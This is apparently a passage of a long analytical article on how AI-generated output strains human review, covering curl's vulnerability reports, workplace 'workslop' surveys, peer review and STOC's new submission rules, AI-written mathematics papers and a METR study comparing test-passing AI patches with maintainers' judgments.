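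So the review burden rose even though the share of good reports had recovered. In the earlier model of making and reviewing work, *p* went back up, but *r* also rose and *v* was often small.

The slides also quote an estimate from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour seems to be an assumption rather than a measurement. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as high severity would reduce the time to 500 hours, which is still a lot of work.

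The reports' length adds to the work. Stenberg complains that they now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat the same explanation several times, even when the problem is simple. curl's policy asks people to explain the issue briefly in their own words instead of pasting in AI text.

AI tools also remain poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, and at grading severity. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and sent the team a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) records that after several hours' work the team accepted one, at low severity, and found that another was an ordinary bug and the other three were limitations curl already documents. The same report listed about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms, so the model was much better at finding mistakes than at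 judging how much they mattered. Stenberg acknowledges that human reporters have the same weakness, and that even before AI they typically rated a flaw several degrees worse than the team did.

Many people run similar tools on the same code, so the team also gets duplicates, and it has to understand a detailed report before recognising it as a duplicate. Every confirmed vulnerability also creates work beyond judging the report. For the October release, Stenberg had to backport 55 separate patches to three older versions that the project still supports.

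AI does save the team some effort. Reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. Some also include a patch. In the November batch, a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unresolved.

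### What the maintainers changed

People often tell Stenberg to ignore AI reports. He replies that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. Some maintainers also sell support for curl and owe their customers secure releases. The project can't stop issuing CVE numbers for minor vulnerabilities either, because a reporter could appeal and get a number from someone else.

The team has paused vulnerability reports once, during July 2026, when it accepted them only from customers with paid support contracts. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, announced a similar pause in *Moratorium* (2026). Readers using language models were reporting errors in his books faster than he could check them, so he will not look at reports sent after 25 November until he has posted updated lists of known errors. A random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent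 reports repeated errors other readers had already reported.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public and only high and critical ones in private, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). A maintainer labels a public report as awaiting assessment, then changes the label to low, medium or no vulnerability, and anyone can comment or object. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work each report needs, but he hopes more people will share it. However, attackers can learn of minor flaws somewhat earlier, before users have a fixed version.

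There are early signs that more people are helping. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 21 November that curl had merged code from over 200 people so far in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and that volunteers were proposing fixes for the newly public bugs. Many of these newcomers use AI themselves. But their fixes also need review, and Stenberg now spends more of his time on that. The new policy can explain only part of the increase in contributors, because the count includes the months before it took effect.

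The second change is the stricter threshold for low severity. Stenberg defends it by arguing that some findings depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Publishing such a finding as a vulnerability protects no one and creates work for security teams wherever curl runs. The threshold also means the maintainers don't have to write an advisory for each of these findings. However, if they dismiss a flaw that does affect someone, users may not learn that they need to update.

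The third change concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. In January Stenberg had written that these weren't a problem, because about 200 automated checks screened them before a person looked at them. By October the number of AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply, and their quality was uneven. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026 suggests that some contributors paste in long AI explanations because they don't understand the change their own tool has made. The project now lets each person have only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. This limits how much review one person can demand and gives contributors a reason to finish a change properly before sending the next.

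None of this has ended the backlog. In early December the scanner produced another 25 findings, all low severity, and the team postponed them until after its next release. Stenberg had already written that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Real flaws, and the people behind the best reports

The gains in security are substantial. Before the Mythos scan in May, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. The flaw that Anthropic found in September was among the worst in curl for a long time, and the team shortened its release cycle by two weeks to release the fix sooner. All these bugs were already in the code, and an attacker with the same tools could have found them.

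Stenberg's warmest praise is for Aisle, a security company whose engineers spent about a year examining curl with their own AI tools. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl. Harry Sintonen, the most successful individual in the first five and a half years of rewards, had 25. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg describes the findings as "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Aisle's staff also did some of the repair work, writing dozens of changes to curl's code.

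This is some evidence that expertise improves the result, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Aisle may have had better tools, and it started earlier, when there were more easy flaws left to find. Stenberg also doesn't say how many of Aisle's findings the team rejected, so nobody can compare Aisle's acceptance rate with the scanner's 11%.

Anthropic's scanner produced findings that reached curl in two ways. In September, a named researcher reported the high-severity flaw with a complete working demonstration, and Stenberg called the report "awesome". The November findings came in bulk by automated email, and most of their security claims did not hold up. The researcher's work may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic probably also assigns people to the most serious findings, which would make the reports they handle look better anyway.

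Stenberg advises people who report flaws to open with a few sentences of their own saying what the problem is and what harm it could do. This tests whether they have understood what their tool found, and if they can't write those sentences, they should study the flaw further before sending anything.

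## AI-written documents passed between office colleagues

The curl team can ban strangers who send it made-up reports, but an office worker usually can't refuse a colleague's memo. However, colleagues share an employer, which pays for both the sender's time and the recipient's, so it has reason to care whether AI saves more time than it wastes. Most of the evidence on this is self-reported.

The best-known survey is about workslop, AI-generated work content that looks finished but does not advance the task, so the recipient must repair it. BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month, and that they spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each incident.

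BetterUp also estimates that workslop makes up 15.4% of "all work received". This is hard to reconcile with the 60% who reported receiving none, because workslop would have to average 38.5% of the work the other 40% received. The 15.4% is more likely an average among only those who received workslop, in which case workslop was about 6% of all work.

### Where the $9 million comes from

BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, and at about $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000. The second figure follows from the first:

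$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 0.40 ≈ $8.9 million.

ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the prevalence as 41%. At that rate the cost is $9.15 million, which is probably why some accounts say "over $9 million".

If the typical recipient dealt with only one incident a month, a monthly cost of $186 would imply pay of about $96 an hour, so they must have dealt with more than one. The preprint *Workslop* describes a later survey by the same organisations, in which recipients lost about 3.4 hours a month. At that rate, $186 implies a more plausible wage of roughly $55 an hour. The lost time is 2% of a recipient's 170-hour working month. If 38% of employees are recipients, as in the later survey, that is about 0.8% of all employees' time, so the $9 million figure sounds large mainly because the firm has many employees.

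### How much of the cost AI adds

The headline figure attributes to AI all the time that people spent on each incident, but colleagues sent one another poor documents long before ChatGPT. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs in February 2026 that an incident takes about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. On that estimate, AI accounts for 20 of the 116 minutes, or about a sixth, which reduces the cost for the firm of 10,000 from $8.9 million to about $1.5 million.

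The lower figure is right only if the sender would have written the document without AI. If AI led someone to send a report that nobody would otherwise have written, AI added all 116 minutes. The next table shows how much this assumption changes the result.

| Documents that exist only because of AI | Minutes per incident due to AI | Yearly cost, firm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $1.5 million |
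| A quarter | 44 | $3.4 million |
| All | 116 | $8.9 million |

None of these figures is net of the time senders saved. Suppose someone needs 90 minutes to write a memo by hand and ten to produce it with AI. If the AI version takes the recipient an extra 20 minutes, together they still save an hour. If the memo would never have existed without AI, they have spent 126 minutes between them on something that may be worth nothing.

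### Guessing which work is AI-made

The survey covered work "that you believe is AI-generated" if it was also unhelpful, low in quality or apparently low in effort. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that this counts only bad AI work. The survey did not measure how often colleagues had sent helpful AI-assisted work, or how much time respondents had saved by using AI themselves. He also notes that about 10% said receiving workslop made a colleague seem *more* creative, capable or reliable, which suggests some people answered carelessly.

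Recipients may blame AI for a clumsy memo that a person wrote, or fail to notice AI text that someone has disguised. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how workers present AI-assisted work, quotes an employee who removes filler from AI reports, swaps in more natural words and sometimes adds a grammatical error so that colleagues will think a person wrote them.

People have good reason to hide their use of AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the quality of the work. They chose to trust 68% of the time when the employee hadn't used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had. In the BetterUp survey, half of recipients thought less of the sender's ability, and about a third did not want to work with the sender again. Part of this reaction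 may be to AI itself rather than to a bad document.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem. Its report recommends building trust within teams and encouraging a more confident "mindset" towards AI, then offers the company's services for doing so. This is a reason to be wary of the company's claim that $9 million is "a floor, not a ceiling", though it doesn't make the survey wrong.

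### Why the sender gains and the recipient pays

Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, complained in September 2026 about "slop grenades that people toss at each other". He gave the example of an AI turning a few points into a long email that the sender hasn't read but colleagues have to review (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). A year earlier he had told staff that using AI was "a baseline expectation".

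The sender saves time and may look productive to a manager who sees only the finished document, while the recipient's extra hour is harder to see. These incentives seem to matter. In the later workslop survey, people sent more workslop if their organisation encouraged AI use, if they had little say in how they used it, or if they didn't feel safe speaking up at work. These correlations don't establish that encouragement causes workslop.

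Before AI, a weak document was often easier to spot. The economists Fahn and Li point out that length, polish and coherence used to be rough signals of effort. Someone who had not thought about a problem rarely wrote ten tidy pages about it. With AI they can, so a colleague has to read the pages to find out whether the writer thought the problem through, much as curl's maintainers have to investigate a plausible report.

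Recipients often have the same AI tools as senders, which also lowers the value of what they receive. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), about 19% of respondents said AI moved work to others rather than removing it. One asked colleagues to assume that anyone with a question had already asked the AI. Under the earlier model, an unchecked AI answer is then worth only the minute or so the recipient would have needed to generate it, however long it takes to read.

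Labelling a draft as AI-generated helps the recipient decide how carefully to read it, but still leaves them to do the checking. One respondent resented polished drafts that came without any warning that they were unchecked. Another was just as angry about drafts labelled as AI-generated with a request to verify them, since the sender was "subcontracting the work".

### Checking has no clear end

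In an essay the Kansas Press Association carried in November 2026, Karen Feigh explains why this checking is hard to limit. The writer of a memo can usually tell when it serves its purpose, but a checker has to decide what to check and how without knowing whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of AI-drafted memos contain a serious error, and a careful reader catches such an error 70% of the time. Then 9% of memos contain an error that the reader misses, and 70% contain none. After a read that finds nothing, the chance that the memo still has an error is 9/(9 + 70), or about 11%. If each read were independent, a second clean read would lower the chance to about 4% and a third to about 1%. In practice they aren't independent, because people tend to overlook the same error twice. The reader also doesn't know either of the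 starting numbers, so they can't work out how many reads are enough.

Anyone who finds an error also has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. Checking is also discouraging when the tool is usually right, because someone may check for an hour and find nothing. She compares this with airport security, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones. If she is right, a more accurate AI could leave fewer errors in drafts but make people worse at catching them.

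Feigh proposes that employers give people the time, training and authority to check the work they are responsible for. This matters most for recipients because, unlike senders, they have to work out what the AI was asked to do and which parts of the document the sender looked at.

### Time saved in Korean workplaces

For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh ran a larger survey on the time people save with AI. They questioned 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the country's workforce. People who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported a 3.8% cut in working time. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. About half of the users reported little or no change.

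Suh and Oh also asked people how much they now produced on each task, taking their output before AI as 100. There was almost no correlation between time saved and output gained (0.008), and 36.1% of users said their output had fallen. Of those, 40% said they weren't yet used to the tools.

The economists conclude that workers mostly took the gains as leisure during the working day. Salaried staff often have a fixed amount to do, so they don't do more when they finish early. But leisure seems to explain only part of the result. It rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. If people were active for most of the day and the entire 3.8% cut in active work had become leisure, the rise would have been more than 3 points.

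A correlation near zero is also compatible with AI having raised output. Suppose AI doubles the speed of two employees. One does the same work in half the time and reports a large time saving but no extra output. The other works the same hours, produces twice as much, and reports extra output but no time saving. Both are twice as productive, yet among people like them the correlation would be negative. The result does suggest that those who cut their hours were not also producing more.

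If that finding holds elsewhere, it is some evidence against the claim about volume, at least for offices, where an employee may have only one monthly report to write, while e-book authors can publish as many books as they like. The finding would also support the lower estimates of workslop's cost, since more of the bad documents would have existed anyway. But the survey asked about output in general, not documents sent to colleagues, and it took place in mid-2025, when many people were new to the tools.

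### What people can report about their own work

Self-reports are reasonable evidence of what people notice and how they feel about it. The workslop surveys show that many desk workers believe they receive poor AI work and that it annoys them. Self-reports are much weaker evidence of time saved or lost, because hardly anyone times their work or knows how long it would have taken without AI. In one trial that Feigh cites, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down by 19%.

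The share of people who admit to sending workslop also depends on wording. In the 2025 survey, 53% of employees admitted that at least some of what they sent might be workslop, but Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reports that only 18% of those who used AI at work admitted to sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality".

Comparisons over time are also easy to get wrong. Osmonbekov describes the 3.4 hours in the later survey as an increase from two hours in 2025, but the 3.4 hours are per month and the two hours are per incident. The share of people who received workslop was 40% in 2025 and 38% in the later survey, so there is no sign that the problem grew.

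### Whether offices gain on balance

Surveys by software companies in 2026 suggest that workers lose a large part of the time AI saves them but still save time overall. Glean, which sells AI tools for searching company information, surveyed 6,000 workers in the US, UK and Australia. *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the workers believed AI saved them 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week giving the tools context, supervising them, fixing their mistakes and switching between them. If the 11 hours don't already account for this work, the net saving is 4.6 hours a week.

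Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, found a similar pattern with smaller numbers. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports that 85% of employees in Workday's survey saved one to seven hours a week, and that nearly 40% of the saved time went on rework. That leaves a net saving of about 0.6 to 4.2 hours a week.

Estimates of the time saved differ too much between surveys for any one figure to be reliable. Glean's 11 hours is about seven times what Korean users reported, assuming the Korean users work a 40-hour week. This may be partly because Glean surveyed "digital workers", and did so a year later, when the tools were better. Among Glean's respondents, 75% said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said it had significantly improved their organisation's performance.

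Time spent repairing AI output isn't necessarily a bad sign. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* describes a survey by the automation company Zapier in which trained employees spent more time refining AI output than untrained ones and were far more likely to think the trade-off worthwhile. Some of that time probably spared colleagues from making the same repairs later.

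A rough comparison also suggests a net gain. Workslop took about 0.8% of US desk workers' time, even if all the time lost in each incident is attributed to AI, while AI saved Korean workers 1.4% of their time on average. The two surveys cover different countries and kinds of worker, and neither measures the damage from unnoticed errors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found firmer evidence of a gain at a customer-support firm, where company records, rather than workers' estimates, showed that agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI. But those agents were answering customers, so the result doesn't show how much time colleagues lose when they pass AI-written documents to one another.

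## Research papers and peer review

Academic journals and conferences used peer review to check work long before AI. An editor sends a paper to a few experts in its field, who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Most reviewers are unpaid and have their own research to do, so journals can't quickly find more of them when more papers arrive. Many researchers also post their papers online as preprints before review. A study can therefore count preprints to measure how much researchers write, and use reviewers' recommendations to see what other experts think of it.

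### Researchers who used AI posted more papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its words fitted the rewrites closely enough.

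One study counted researchers as AI users from the first abstract that a detector flagged as AI-assisted. It compared the change in their output with the change for similar researchers who were never flagged. AI users posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

The increase was largest among people who probably write in a second language. Researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that AI mostly saved time on writing, not on the research itself.

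The exact percentages are uncertain. The detector can flag authors only when they post a paper, and each new paper is another chance to be flagged, so authors entering a productive spell are more likely to count as AI users. The detector also misses authors who edit AI text heavily, which puts some AI users in the comparison group. The results support the claim about volume, but they don't show how much of the increase AI caused. They also reflect the models of 2023 and early 2024.

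### Elaborate prose became a bad sign

The same team asked whether AI had made good papers harder to recognise. They scored writing complexity with a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

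Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI language often disguises weak research. Complex language may also be a sign of light editing. AI-assisted papers had more complex language on average in all three archives, so the most complex ones may come from authors who left the AI's text alone, and who may also take less care over their research. Under either explanation, reviewers can no longer treat elaborate prose as a sign of careful work.

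The reversal doesn't show that AI-assisted papers were worse on average, because it only compares those papers with one another. The measure of publication is also crude, since review often takes many months and a preprint from spring 2024 had very little time to get through it. The team allowed for the month each preprint was posted, but their measure still partly reflects how fast a paper got through review.

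### Submissions in 2026

Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after ChatGPT came out, according to Bichler and Gopal's *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026). Submissions to computer-science conferences have grown much faster. The table combines Bichler and Gopal's figures for ICLR with those in *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. The figure for STOC 2027 comes from STOC's public list of papers.

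| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 7,404 for 2024 | 19,814 for 2026, about 60,000 for 2027 |
| STOC (theory) | about 800 each for 2025 and 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 |
| ITCS (theory) | 2026 | 66% more for 2027 |
| SODA (algorithms) | 2026 | 50% more for 2027 |

ICLR's growth partly reflects the boom in AI research, so the theory conferences are better evidence that AI tools are raising output. ICLR still illustrates the load on reviewers. From 2024 to 2026 it collected about 3.9 reviews per submission. At that rate it needed 29,000 reviews for 2024 and 78,000 for 2026, and would need about 236,000 for 2027.

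The increase matters more if reviewers can't reject most of the extra papers at a glance, and some evidence suggests they can't. Matthew Sag, a law professor who helps run two academic roundtables, read 60 to 80 submissions last year. In *The unwritten and the unread*, he describes only one as pure AI slop, though he thought many others showed signs of AI drafting. Bichler and Gopal interpret data from *Organization Science* as showing that editors rejected much of the surge for contributing too little, not for technical errors. Some of the new papers are also good. The computer scientist Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major theory conferences, is becoming more frequent.

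### How extra papers drive away good authors

Bichler and Gopal built a mathematical model of what happens to a journal when weak papers become cheap to produce. Reviewers receive genuine contributions along with two kinds of junk: flawed papers, and papers that are correct but trivial. AI screening can remove some of the flawed ones. Whatever is left joins a queue for human reviewers, and the expected wait is

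*T* = 1/(*μ* − *M*),

where *μ* is the number of papers that reviewers can handle in a month and *M* is the number that arrive. The wait grows steeply as the journal fills up. With room for 100 papers a month, going from 98 arrivals to 99 doubles it from half a month to a month.

Authors of genuine work can submit to the journal or publish somewhere with less review. In the model, more capable authors gain more from the journal because it rewards substance and their work has more of it. When the wait lengthens, the least capable of the journal's genuine authors leave first.

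To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 100 genuine authors finish a paper each month, with capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each author will wait up to as many months as their capability, so an author with capability 4 will wait up to four months. An author also does as many units of substantive work as their capability if they aim at the journal, and half as many if they don't.

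| Junk papers a month | Wait | Genuine papers sent to the journal | Average substance of those papers | Total substance, all authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 month | 90 | 5.5 | 498 |
| about 20 | 2 months | 80 | 6.0 | 490 |
| about 60 | 6 months | 40 | 8.0 | 410 |

When the number of junk papers rises from 9 to 60, the average quality of the journal's genuine papers rises by 45%, because only the strongest authors still find the wait worthwhile. The total amount of substantive work falls by 18%, because the other authors do less of it. An editor who looked only at the journal's genuine papers would think things were going well. The average quality of everything the journal publishes might not rise, since reviewers accept some junk by mistake.

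The fall in the total depends on the assumption that authors do less substantive work when they aim elsewhere. If they did the same work and posted it on arXiv instead, the journal's loss of papers would not be a loss to science. The model also holds reviewing time fixed, although a journal can recruit more reviewers given enough time. Nobody has yet shown that genuine authors are leaving journals for this reason.

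### When reviewers reward polish

Whether a journal makes authors do more substantive work depends on what its reviewers reward. In the model, authors divide their effort between substance and presentation. If only substance counts as output, a journal gets more of it than an automated checking service would, as long as

(credit for a unit of polish) / (credit for a unit of substance) < *κ*/*ρ*,

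where *κ* is the cost of polish and *ρ* is how strongly polish and substance compete for an author's time. AI lowers *κ*. If it leaves *ρ* unchanged, the limit on the right falls, and a journal whose reviewers are mildly impressed by good presentation can go from helping to harming without the reviewers changing at all.

In one of Bichler and Gopal's examples, reducing the effort needed for polish by a fifth turns a 6% gain in substantive work into a 2% loss. They had to choose extreme values to get this result, with substance requiring at least 200 times as much effort as polish. If AI made polishing a paper take no time at all, polish would no longer draw effort away from substance. The result gives journals a reason to be careful about rewarding presentation, but it is not a prediction that doing so will cause harm.

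Reviewers seem to respond to presentation. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, a one-point difference in a reviewer's presentation score went with a change in their overall rating about 40% as large as the change that went with a one-point difference in their contribution score. Part of this is probably reasonable, since a clear paper is easier to check.

If reviewers also accept some of the junk, a journal's approval is worth less, so more good authors leave, which makes the approval worth less again. In Bichler and Gopal's numerical example, 97% of genuine authors submit when junk is scarce. The share falls gradually to 29% as junk increases, and then another small increase takes it to zero. Removing the junk afterwards doesn't necessarily bring authors back, since nobody gains by being the first to return. The example assumes that reviewers accept trivial papers as readily as genuine ones, which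 is very pessimistic. If reviewers never accepted trivial papers, good authors would still face long waits, but the journal's approval would keep its value.

### Mathematics, where software can check the proof

Screening for errors can't remove papers that are correct but trivial. Mathematics is a good example because software can check a proof almost completely. A proof assistant such as Lean requires the author to write every step in a formal language, and a small program then checks that each step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, readers don't have to trust the author or reconstruct the argument to know that it is right. In the earlier model of making and reviewing, this removes most of the error-checking part of *r*.

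AI has proved major results in mathematics. A group of Fields medallists, winners of one of the subject's highest honours, acknowledged this at the start of a September 2026 declaration published on Tao's blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

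On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

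Three out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found within a day. Someone still has to read every proof that no computer has checked. The withdrawals also show how an error can spread when a model writes papers that build on one another. Proof assistants catch slips such as sign errors.

### What a proof check leaves out

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, which requires knowledge of the subject but usually takes much less time than checking the proof. Bichler and Gopal used Lean to check parts of the algebra in their own model. This rules out certain mistakes but doesn't show whether real reviewers and authors behave as the model assumes.

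A proof check also doesn't show whether a theorem matters or whether anyone understands why it is true. This is the 25 medallists' main concern. As summarised in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, they argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure because whoever did so had generally found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea, sometimes over decades, until students could learn it.

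AI companies now use unsolved problems as a benchmark for their models. The medallists argue that producing answers ever faster could damage the conditions in which ideas develop, even when the answers are correct. Companies have announced some solutions too hastily to write them up well, identify what is new or credit earlier work. The medallists also worry about training, because mathematicians set students problems partly to teach them how to do research.

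More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, but some mathematicians disagree. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the objections "will not age well". Mathematicians already rely on proofs that no one person can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

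His example shows that many people can share the understanding of a proof. It is weaker evidence that they can keep up, because mathematicians built the classification over decades and learned its parts along the way, while OpenAI released all its manuscripts on one day. Even the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The number of new methods mathematicians get out of these proofs would be a better test of the medallists' worry than the number of problems solved, but it is too early to know what that number will be.

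### Research done by AI agents

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, so judging whether a study is sound is difficult. Bichler and Gopal describe how 35 laboratories run by people deployed 936 AI agents, which produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. In blind comparisons with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher on experimental rigour and on how well the measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance.

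The experiment also tested whether referees who saw only a paper's text could catch mistakes. They flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. Access to the data and code would presumably help, but would also make each review take longer.

### STOC's new rules

STOC changed its rules for 2027 because people who don't understand an important problem or its field can now use AI to write a paper that solves it. Its organisers worry about a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. They call the new rules experiments.

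Each author may appear on at most five submissions, a limit meant to give the committee enough time to discuss papers properly. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. They received 1,665, which is about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members even if only one member handles each paper. Submissions might have risen further without the limit, but it didn't keep them near the old level. The limit affects only very productive authors, so it can't prevent an increase that comes from many new authors submitting one paper each.

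For 2027, ICLR allows up to 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. It still received about three times as many submissions as the year before, if STOC's figure is right. The rule also prevents new researchers with two good papers from submitting both.

STOC also makes submissions public under their authors' names. The organisers hope that authors will then submit only finished work they are willing to stand behind. Reviewers can also put a public paper into an AI tool without breaching confidentiality. The drawback is that named submissions make it easier for reviewers to rely on an author's reputation and institution, which Kusumegi and colleagues warn they may do more as good writing becomes less informative.

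The most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result, why it matters and how the proof works. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The video makes it more work to submit a paper that the author doesn't understand. In the earlier example, a good item was worth 30 hours and took half an hour to make with AI, so submitting was worthwhile even if the item had only a 1-in-60 chance of being good. If recording a talk takes six hours, that threshold rises to more than 1 in 5. But good papers need a video too, and six hours for each of 1,665 papers comes to about 10,000 hours, most of it probably spent by people who understand their results.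 The rule may also disadvantage people who are less fluent in spoken English, at a time when AI has made it easier for them to write papers.

STOC will also give substantial weight to how clearly a paper is written, and may reject unclear papers without a full review. This saves reviewers time, but it rewards clear writing, which AI can increasingly produce. Bichler and Gopal's model describes this risk. A talk is harder to delegate to AI, although an author could still memorize an AI-written script.

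There is no evidence yet on whether the rules improve the quality of papers or talks, because STOC doesn't announce its decisions until 1 February 2027 and the conference takes place in June. STOC treats any paper without a video as withdrawn, and the number withdrawn for this reason will be an earlier sign. The count of 1,665 dates from before the video deadline of 16 November. It will be hard to tell which rule made a difference, since the organisers introduced them all in the same year.

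## Code that passes its tests but fails maintainers' review

Programmers check much of their code with automated tests, which run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. A project can repeat thousands of these checks on every change with little effort. But unlike a proof assistant, tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and they can't show whether the next programmer will understand the code. A project's maintainers judge both when they review a pull request, which they either merge into the project's code or send back for changes.

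Many benchmarks for AI coding rely on tests alone. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch, or set of edits, for each problem and gets credit if the tests pass. To check whether a score of 60% means that a model could solve 60% of a project's problems, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review patches that had passed.

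### What four maintainers would merge

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had originally merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people but not which ones.

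After adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge averaged 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. According to METR, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid patch had failed the tests.

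The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between their gaps may be due to how strict each reviewer was.

### Allowing for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged every one of them. A model whose patches were exactly as good as the human ones would therefore also score about 68%. METR allows for this by dividing each acceptance rate by the human one:

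adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68.

A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning maintainers accepted its patches half as often as human ones. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

METR reports the average gap both ways, as 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. If *t* is the average share of patches that pass the tests and *m* the average share that maintainers accept, then

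*t* − *m* = 34.9 and *t* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives *t* ≈ 58 and *m* ≈ 23.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

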